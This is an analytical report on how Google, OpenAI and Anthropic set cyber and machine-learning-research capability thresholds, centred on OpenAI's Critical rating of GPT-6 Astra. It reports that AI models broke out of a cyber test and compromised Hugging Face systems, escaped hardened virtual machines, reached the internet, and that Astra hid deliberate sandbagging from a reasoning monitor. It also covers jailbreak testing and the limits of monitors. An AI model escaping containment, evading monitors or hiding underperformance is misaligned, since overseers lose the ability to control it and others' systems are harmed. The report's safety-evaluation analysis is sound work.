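This patching can change whether a model meets a capability threshold, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model can exploit 100 important systems in January. Maintainers use it to find and fix the flaws, and by June it can exploit only 10, which may no longer count as "many" hardened systems. The reverse can happen if companies install large amounts of new, unchecked software. In the Forum's view, today's advanced capability may also become an ordinary part of defence.

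Google's baseline does not settle this problem. Without generative AI, attackers would lose their new tools, but defenders would also lose the fixes that AI helped them find. An assessor who removes AI only from the attackers will calculate a larger uplift than one who removes it from both sides. "Additional expected harm" could likewise mean all the harm that a model helps to cause, or that harm minus whatever the model helps to prevent. On the second reading, a very dangerous model could stay below the threshold because it was also very good at defence. OpenAI's thresholds avoid this ambiguity because they describe only what the model can do to a target.

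### How well to protect the weights

Google recommends moderate security for the weights of a model that reaches its cyber threshold. In 2025 it suggested the second level on RAND's scale. It reasoned that theft would help attackers but that defences might also improve, so the net harm was too uncertain to justify stricter measures that would slow innovation. In 2026 Google raised the recommendation to what it calls security level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures can include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk and 24-hour incident response.

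That leaves a mismatch, because Google says well-resourced state actors might be interested in such a model. It still considers higher security probably unwarranted, because defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and society could adapt. Google does recommend level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. Level 3 can include measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone.

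Google's argument depends on how quickly defenders can adapt. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post of 1 December 2026 by the British government's NCSC, gives reason to doubt that they can adapt in time. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that do not meet recognised security standards. It told organisations to install fixes within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot maintain. A company that needs a year to replace an old system cannot do so in the weeks after a model's weights are stolen. The assessment followed AISI's tests of models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a thief may be able to largely disable those safeguards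 in a stolen model.

In the same assessment, the NCSC expects downloadable models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, since they trail the leading models by about four to six months. Stricter security against theft would therefore delay attackers' access by months at most, unless the gap widens. The agency also cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and it thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

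A delay of a few months still matters a good deal when a single software project can fix a thousand flaws in one month. This is a reasonable case for level 3 security while a model is well ahead of anything attackers can download, and for relaxing it once they can download an equivalent. Google's framework would allow the relaxation, because it lets the company lower its recommendation when public models with weaker security have similar abilities. Google also says that its own security often exceeds the recommended levels. But the recommendation is meant for the whole industry, and a developer that followed it exactly would be using security designed to stop criminals and insiders to protect a model that states may want to steal.

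## How OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra crossed its Critical cyber threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had rated its earlier models, including the previous leader GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

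OpenAI was already tightening its controls. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of a cyber test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

### Tests on known flaws

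ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the faulty code, a description of the flaw and the fix, and tries to build a working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that graders check for 16 intermediate abilities, the last of which is running any code the attacker chooses. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it achieves this in any of five attempts.

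Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring is generous, since a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get full credit on about 97% of the flaws. OpenAI also suspects contamination, meaning Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one that was already public.

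OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this version. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score was roughly three times that higher figure, compared with seven times the original one. An appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September lists Astra's score as 31.5%, without explaining the change. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown.

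Astra also discovered two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploits. This discovery is more directly relevant to the Critical threshold than either score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, while ExploitBench supplies known ones.

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and also rated High.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
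|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known browser-engine flaws | 78.5% | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | Exploit flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5–11.5% | 5.5% | 31.5–39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in many kinds of software | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 22 programs | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

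Astra was only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws in browser engines. Its lead was much larger on Sandbox Bench, whose targets resemble software in OpenAI's internal systems. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days, so at least nine of Astra's ten successes used a zero-day. OpenAI says it does not rely on the targeted programs alone to contain its models.

The ExploitGym score also understates Astra's performance on the challenges that can be solved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws in an earlier version allow a full exploit. If that also holds for the version OpenAI used, Astra solved about two-thirds of the solvable challenges.

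### Attacks on a browser and an operating system

The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from longer runs against real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. In most work of this kind, a human researcher directs the agent toward promising parts of the program and away from dead ends. Astra had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 helper agents.

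In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack got past the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the computer.

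In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. An attacker would first need some access to the computer, so this attack is less serious alone than the browser attack, but the two could be dangerous together.

OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers but has not named the products, because some systems may still be unpatched. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well defended the targets were.

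### Irregular's results

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, evaluated Astra for OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in. Assuming the same price per unit of text, each success cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

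Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the seven Elite ones. Irregular graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the grades are only a rough guide to actual difficulty. Seven challenges is also a small sample. A model that could solve one in five Elite challenges would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

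Irregular also ran ten long attack scenarios, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It showed little improvement on shorter tasks that tested its ability to avoid defences, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Differences between its tests and OpenAI's may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. Irregular had disabled the sandbox in its browser challenge, so Astra's success there fell short of a complete compromise. OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. The two companies also chose different targets and may define "hardened" differently.

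A success is stronger evidence of capability than a failure is of incapability, because the testers may have given the model too little time or help. Irregular's finding therefore does not refute OpenAI's, though it suggests that Astra could not routinely beat hardened targets.

### Did the evidence meet the threshold?

OpenAI did not specify whether Astra met the Critical threshold through zero-day exploits or through a novel attack, but its summary of the decision closely matches the zero-day criterion. The table compares the evidence with each part of the threshold.

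| Part of the threshold | Strongest evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Browser, operating system, Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber | Very little |
| All severity levels | Flaws ranging from altering text messages on a phone to taking over a browser | Examples only, with no results by severity |
| Many hardened systems | One browser and one operating system | Only two cases described in detail |
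| Critical systems | Widely used software | No industrial or military system among the published results |
| No human intervention | Experts gave no technical guidance | Experts noticed that the first browser build was too weak and set a new target |
| A novel attack from a high-level goal | The browser attack; nine of Irregular's ten scenarios | No test against an active security team |

The experts' intervention in the browser test seems minor. They corrected the target without showing Astra how to attack it, although Astra had not detected the missing protections.

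The largest gap is that the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the published evidence covers only two hardened products. OpenAI could count every computer that runs them, but then a single exploit for any popular program would qualify, and "many" would add almost nothing to the threshold. Astra's other zero-days affected a much wider range of software, but the published evidence doesn't show that this software was as well defended.

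Two successes are still some evidence of how the model would do against other targets. A model that could beat only one hardened target in five would succeed on both of two attempts 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that OpenAI tried no other targets. The system card mentions "several" supervised evaluations but describes only two, so there may have been failures that would weaken this evidence.

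On a strict reading, OpenAI did not publicly demonstrate that Astra met every part of the zero-day route. Astra later succeeded on AISI's unmonitored simulated network, which gave some further support to the claim that it met the novel-attack route.

The designation was still a sensible decision. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs might reveal more ability. It also found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to, but it makes low scores less reassuring. Waiting for a third or fourth hardened target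 would have delayed the safeguards for little benefit.

### A halt in theory and pauses in practice

Instead of the halt that its framework requires for a Critical model, OpenAI made a series of partial pauses, some of them in response to Hugging Face:

- After the July incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
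- From 7 August, it paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A significant number of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer.
- From 20 September to 1 October, after Astra's release, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI later explained.

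These pauses disrupted OpenAI's work, though smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt" rather than "slow".

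OpenAI has a possible defence, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. On 7 August it listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. If that list was enough, the halt could have begun and ended on the same day. Elsewhere, however, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and listing safeguards does not by itself meet that requirement.

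The timing also meant that the rule had little effect. Through most of August, OpenAI said Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so Astra was never publicly designated as Critical while waiting for safeguards. A developer can avoid a mandatory halt by delaying the designation until its safeguards are ready, although in this case OpenAI had begun adding safeguards as soon as it suspected the threshold might apply.

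OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

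### What the public could use

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. This version could review code and fix flaws but refused to write exploits, even to prove that a flaw was real. A small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to offer approved defenders a less restricted configuration called Daybreak Blue.

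Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. How much the restrictions help therefore depends on how well OpenAI vets its users and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. In tests using prompts designed to defeat the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve requests for other defences, such as classifiers and account bans, to catch. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

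Astra could also cause harm without a malicious user. To test for this, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left surrounding infrastructure open to attack, imitating the conditions at Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 48–60% of cases across several versions of the test, while Astra never did.

OpenAI added monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions as a second defence. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs while the agent is acting, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning could also make the monitor less reliable. Because of these limits, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour, and the evidence about that behaviour comes mostly from artificial tests.

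### How Google and Anthropic classified their models

In 2025, Google reported its first cyber alert, after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for the cyber uplift level without reaching the level itself. An alert calls for closer assessment and signals that a later model might reach the level. It does not trigger the safeguards that a critical capability level requires.

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, so its models have no comparable rating. But in practice, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous. It announced the model in April 2026 and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

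Epoch AI examined whether the model justified this caution. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

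Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Astra's results are similar, with a small gain on SEC-Bench Pro and larger gains in turning flaws into attacks.

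Scores on Irregular's long attack scenarios can be roughly compared across developers. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that the companies' published scores were comparable. The table also includes Irregular's later results for the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Developer's cyber rating | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google's critical level | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No cyber level in current policy | 16.6% |
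| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No cyber level in current policy | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No cyber level in current policy | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 59% |

On this test, Mythos Preview was about as capable as a model that OpenAI rated High, but its zero-days point to a higher rating. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says that it autonomously found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. If that is accurate, its targets fit the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" better than the two that OpenAI described for Astra. OpenAI was the first of the two companies to apply a Critical label, but Anthropic may have had a model with the relevant ability months earlier.

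The difference mattered in August, when OpenAI was pausing work and Anthropic was not. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. According to Axios, Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Those breaches involved the same kind of danger that had led OpenAI to pause, though they do not show that Anthropic's safeguards for ordinary use had failed.

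## Machine-learning research thresholds

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat great skill at machine-learning (ML) research as a route to severe harm, even though inventing a better training method does not itself harm anyone. Google recommends tighter security for models with this skill than for models skilled at cyberattacks or weapons.

### Why faster research counts as a danger

Faster AI research would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Suppose a developer expects to take two years to build a model capable of severe cyberattacks. If research becomes four times as fast, the model would arrive in six months, but hospitals would need just as long as before to replace their old computers. Google calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it could reduce society's ability to manage many kinds of AI risk.

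Models skilled at AI research could also help more people obtain dangerous models. In 2024, Google warned that such a model, if mismanaged, could help malicious actors develop cutting-edge systems of their own. Someone who stole one and had enough computing power could use it to train a stronger successor without any safeguards, whereas stealing an ordinary model would provide only the abilities it already has.

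Oversight may not keep up either. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At five times the usual pace, six months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. Anthropic also promises extra analyses of much more capable models, but its staff would have to produce those more often too. OpenAI fears that its oversight would fail to identify new risks, including the risk of losing control of the model.

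In September 2025, Google added two more reasons: models skilled at AI research may also be better able to undermine human control, and their skill gives developers an incentive to use them more widely, which is riskier. As its reasons changed, Google also changed how it classified ML research. It treated ML research as a misuse risk until September 2025, when it created a separate domain for it, and in April 2026 it combined that domain with misalignment.

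### Acceleration and automation

The thresholds describe two different changes. Acceleration means that AI progress speeds up. Automation means that the research no longer needs people.

AI can accelerate research without automating it. If a coding assistant halves the time each experiment takes, research speeds up even though people still choose every experiment. A model that replaced a team of 20 at the same speed and cost would automate the team's work but leave the pace of research unchanged. The pace would probably rise later, because the developer could run more copies of the model as soon as it had the chips, without recruiting anyone.

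Acceleration leaves less time to prepare, whether people or models do the research. Automation removes the people who might notice a problem or refuse to continue, and it makes model theft more dangerous because a thief would no longer need a staff of experts. Evidence of acceleration comes from how quickly better models appear, while testers can look for automation by giving a model a research team's work.

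### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Google has always had one threshold for each change, but it has rewritten both twice.

| Version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by making algorithmic progress three times as fast | Could automate the whole research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
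| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can accelerate AI progress substantially from 2020–2024 rates, for example to twice the pace, or has already done so | Can automate the whole pipeline at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | Has accelerated AI progress substantially from historical rates | Can automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

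The acceleration threshold originally depended on what a model could do, but it now depends on whether the model has already sped up research. A model that could double the pace of research no longer meets the threshold if nobody has yet used it for research. Google requires a safety case before any high-risk internal use of a model at a critical level, such as automating ML research. But a model reaches the acceleration level only after someone has used it to speed up research, so that first use could go ahead without a safety case. Google might still identify the model in time through its alert thresholds, which it sets slightly earlier, or through the automation level, which still depends on what the model can do.

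Google's own rate of progress is useful evidence of how much a model can help with ML research, because Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. In cybersecurity, by contrast, criminals may work much harder than Google's testers to draw out a model's hacking ability.

The change from "3X" in 2024 to "2x" in 2025 looks like a lower threshold, but the two figures measure different things. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more performance from the same computing power. AI progress also includes the gains from using more computing power. Anthropic's policy has an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year:

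*normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times*

*algorithmic progress three times as fast: 3 × (3 × 3 × 3) = 81 times*

Since 81 is 9 × 9, the second case is two normal years of progress in one. On these figures, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace of AI progress, so Google's two thresholds would be the same.

Version 3.0 removed the number and the dates. The years 2020–2024 mostly came before AI did much of the research, whereas "historical rates" could include 2025 and 2026. Including those years would raise the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach. "Substantially" could mean anything from perhaps one and a half times the old pace to three times or more. Two assessors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Google had crossed the threshold.

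The cost condition for automation has become easier to meet. Version 1.0 required a model to do the work at "a fraction" of the cost, whereas a comparable cost is now enough. If a team costs $10 million a year and a model does the same work for $9 million, the costs are comparable, but few people would call the model's cost "a fraction" of the team's.

The change from the pipeline to "any team" is harder to judge because "any" has two meanings. A model could qualify by replacing at least one team, such as a small group that cleans training data, or it might have to be able to replace whichever team an assessor picks. Google probably intends the second meaning, since it says a model at this level could let someone reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time. Even with that meaning, testing teams one by one could miss the work of coordinating them, which the older wording covered.

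### How much automation speeds up research

When AI speeds up one part of a project, the other parts limit the benefit. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)*

Suppose developing a new generation of models takes 20 weeks, with 16 weeks of programming and analysis and four weeks of waiting for large training runs. An AI that did the programming and analysis ten times as fast would cut the 16 weeks to 1.6. The waiting would still take four weeks, so the generation would take 5.6 weeks and research would be 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI programmed and analysed instantly, the four weeks of waiting would limit the speedup to five times.

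| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |

With an AI that works ten times as fast, a developer would have to speed up about 56% of the work to double the pace of research, and about 89% to make research five times as fast.

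Full automation removes the ceiling, which helps explain why Google wrote in 2024 that it could enable "hyperbolic growth". In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each is quicker than the last, in this case because better AI also improves AI faster. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Real research would run short of chips, electricity or ideas long before reaching that limit, but it could still change a great deal in those two years.

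The speed-up formula is only a rough guide. It treats the slow part of the work as fixed, but if programming took little effort, researchers might redesign their experiments to need shorter training runs, which would raise the maximum speed-up. The formula also measures time saved rather than the amount of work done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. If much of that work is experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, it may speed up research only a little.

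### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. An assistant as productive as the researcher would double the available labour. By the formula above, that would at most double the pace of research, and the gain would probably be smaller because the supply of chips would still limit experiments.

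OpenAI regards High mainly as a warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By that point, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. The only specific safeguard it lists for High in self-improvement is strong security, which is less than it requires for High in cybersecurity.

A model reaches Critical when it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two indicators:

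- The leading indicator, meant to give early notice, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator, which shows the effect after it has begun, is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must cause this, and the pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, sped up to four weeks.

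OpenAI presents both indicators as signs of full automation. The leading indicator does describe automation, but the lagging one describes acceleration and could be met without full automation. If AI did 90% of the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 5.3 times as fast.

As with cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company is working towards something close to this threshold. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved in the process of self-improvement.

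### Anthropic's threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

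Anthropic now has one research threshold, which a model can reach in two ways. The first is automation, where models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines competitive as within a factor of five of the human cost. A model that cost $50 million to do $10 million of human work would meet this limit, but it would probably not meet Google's standard of "approximately comparable" cost.

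The second way is a dramatic acceleration, with three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate.
2. The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

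Under Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company would have expected without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as its fastest extended run without such help. An extended run must cover at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release cannot set the baseline. In the example above, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. If an earlier extended run had reached 12-fold a year, the requirement would rise to 144-fold.

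Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 clarified that it did not. Doubling productivity can produce much less than double the progress, because if the supply of chips stays the same, researchers may spend the extra time waiting for experiments to finish.

The threshold also covers other fields in which sudden progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests its models only on AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. Very fast AI research could also create the other threats by itself.

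| Developer | Acceleration | Automation | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (version 3.1) | Substantially faster than historical rates | The work of any capabilities team at Google | Stricter security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| OpenAI (version 2, Critical) | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
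| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Twice the baseline rate | All research scientists and research engineers | Logs of all critical AI development work; risk reports with outside review |

### How late OpenAI's lagging indicator triggers

In OpenAI's example, a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 takes four. If "several months" means seven, about seven and a half of these shorter generations fit into the period. Each brings 20 weeks' worth of 2024 progress, so the total is

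*7 months × 5 = 35 months of progress*

About seven months' worth of progress would have happened anyway, and the acceleration accounts for the other 28. OpenAI would meet the lagging indicator only after all of this had happened.

This calculation is the basis of *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post assumes six months at five times the normal pace, which gives 30 months of progress, and rounds this to about three years. It notes that this estimate is generous to OpenAI, because the calculation assumes that research jumps straight to that pace and then accelerates no further. If the pace instead climbed steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, that year would add 36 months of progress before the seven-month period began.

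The post also argues that nobody could measure the indicator. OpenAI does not define "several months" or a "generational" improvement, and it gives no way to decide whether two steps between models are equivalent. Even the best-measured trend, the pace of improvement in algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), is uncertain. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error.

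That goes a little too far. If both the 2024 pace and the new pace had this much uncertainty, with independent errors, a measured fivefold acceleration would have a 95% range of roughly 2.2 to 11 times. An assessor could be fairly confident that research had sped up a lot, but could not distinguish a fivefold acceleration from a 2.5-fold one. A few months of data would probably give an even wider range. This supports the post's complaint about precision, but also weakens the case for waiting until the measured figure reaches exactly five.

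### What the leading indicator adds

The 35-month figure applies only to the lagging indicator. OpenAI joins the two indicators with "or", so it would have to halt if it recognised a superhuman research scientist before research had sped up. That order of events is plausible, because AI would have to speed up at least 80% of the work to make research five times as fast, and an AI that could do so might well outperform human scientists already. The lagging indicator would then be a backstop in case tests had failed to reveal the model's ability. A demanding standard makes some sense for a backstop, since a single good release could otherwise stop a company's research.

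The post dismisses the leading indicator as coming too late to act on, because it applies only once a model does AI research better than the best people. It also objects that OpenAI offers no test for the indicator. The second objection is more serious, because an indicator can give early notice only if assessors can tell when a model has met it. OpenAI does not say whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or better than the best, or how to classify an agent that designs experiments brilliantly but chooses poor questions.

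Research could also speed up without a superhuman agent. Ten thousand copies of a merely competent researcher might achieve more than the few hundred people they assist. If they made OpenAI's research four times as fast, they would still not meet either indicator. OpenAI would probably have rated the model High by then, but that rating does not require a halt.

Anthropic's threshold would close most of this gap. If Anthropic also took seven months to confirm an acceleration, a doubled pace would bring 14 months of progress in that time instead of 35. Anthropic could also act sooner, because its threshold applies when it *expects* progress to double. However, false alarms would be more likely, because a twofold change is harder to distinguish from measurement error.

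The LessWrong post instead proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. It also calls for an independent body to make the judgement, since OpenAI currently certifies its own results. The author concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and, in a comment, agrees that an immediate pause would be ideal but considers a future threshold more politically acceptable.

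In May, the post estimated that developers had roughly two years to prepare. The latest reports put the longest horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of two months of work in about 11 months, around the autumn of 2027. It is much easier to check whether a model has reached a given time horizon than whether it is a "superhuman" agent, and developers would have warning before research accelerates. But METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so a model could reach the threshold while still being poor at choosing what to research. The horizon would work better as a trigger for close assessment than as the only condition for a halt.

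### Why Google recommends stronger security

Google recommends level 3 on RAND's security scale for models that reach its acceleration threshold and level 4 for those that reach its automation threshold. Both recommendations date from February 2025, when Google first attached RAND levels to its thresholds. Both are stricter than the level 2+ it now recommends for models that reach its thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

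The main reason for the difference is that the harm from a stolen research model could keep growing. A thief could use it to build stronger models and gain other critical capabilities, which could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. Google expects better defences to offset part of the harm from a theft in the case of cyberattacks. It makes no such assumption about full automation, and warns that a theft could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against the thief's rapidly improving AI.

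Acceleration gets the lower of the two security levels because Google expects it to come from systems of models built into a company's way of working. A thief who took only the weights would lack the software, data and experienced researchers. This reasoning doesn't apply to full automation, because a model that needs no researchers could be nearly as useful to anyone with enough computing power. Google therefore suggests isolating the weights further at level 4, strengthening data-centre security and reducing the number of ways into the system, though it accepts that these measures may slow innovation considerably.

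For its automated research threshold, Anthropic similarly recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4. It also wants protection against a company's own staff, including the chief executive, because an insider with an unrestricted research model could misuse it without stealing it.

Google stresses that the whole industry must adopt level 4. If three companies had equally capable models and only one protected its weights well, a thief would attack one of the others.

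## Evidence on whether models automate AI research

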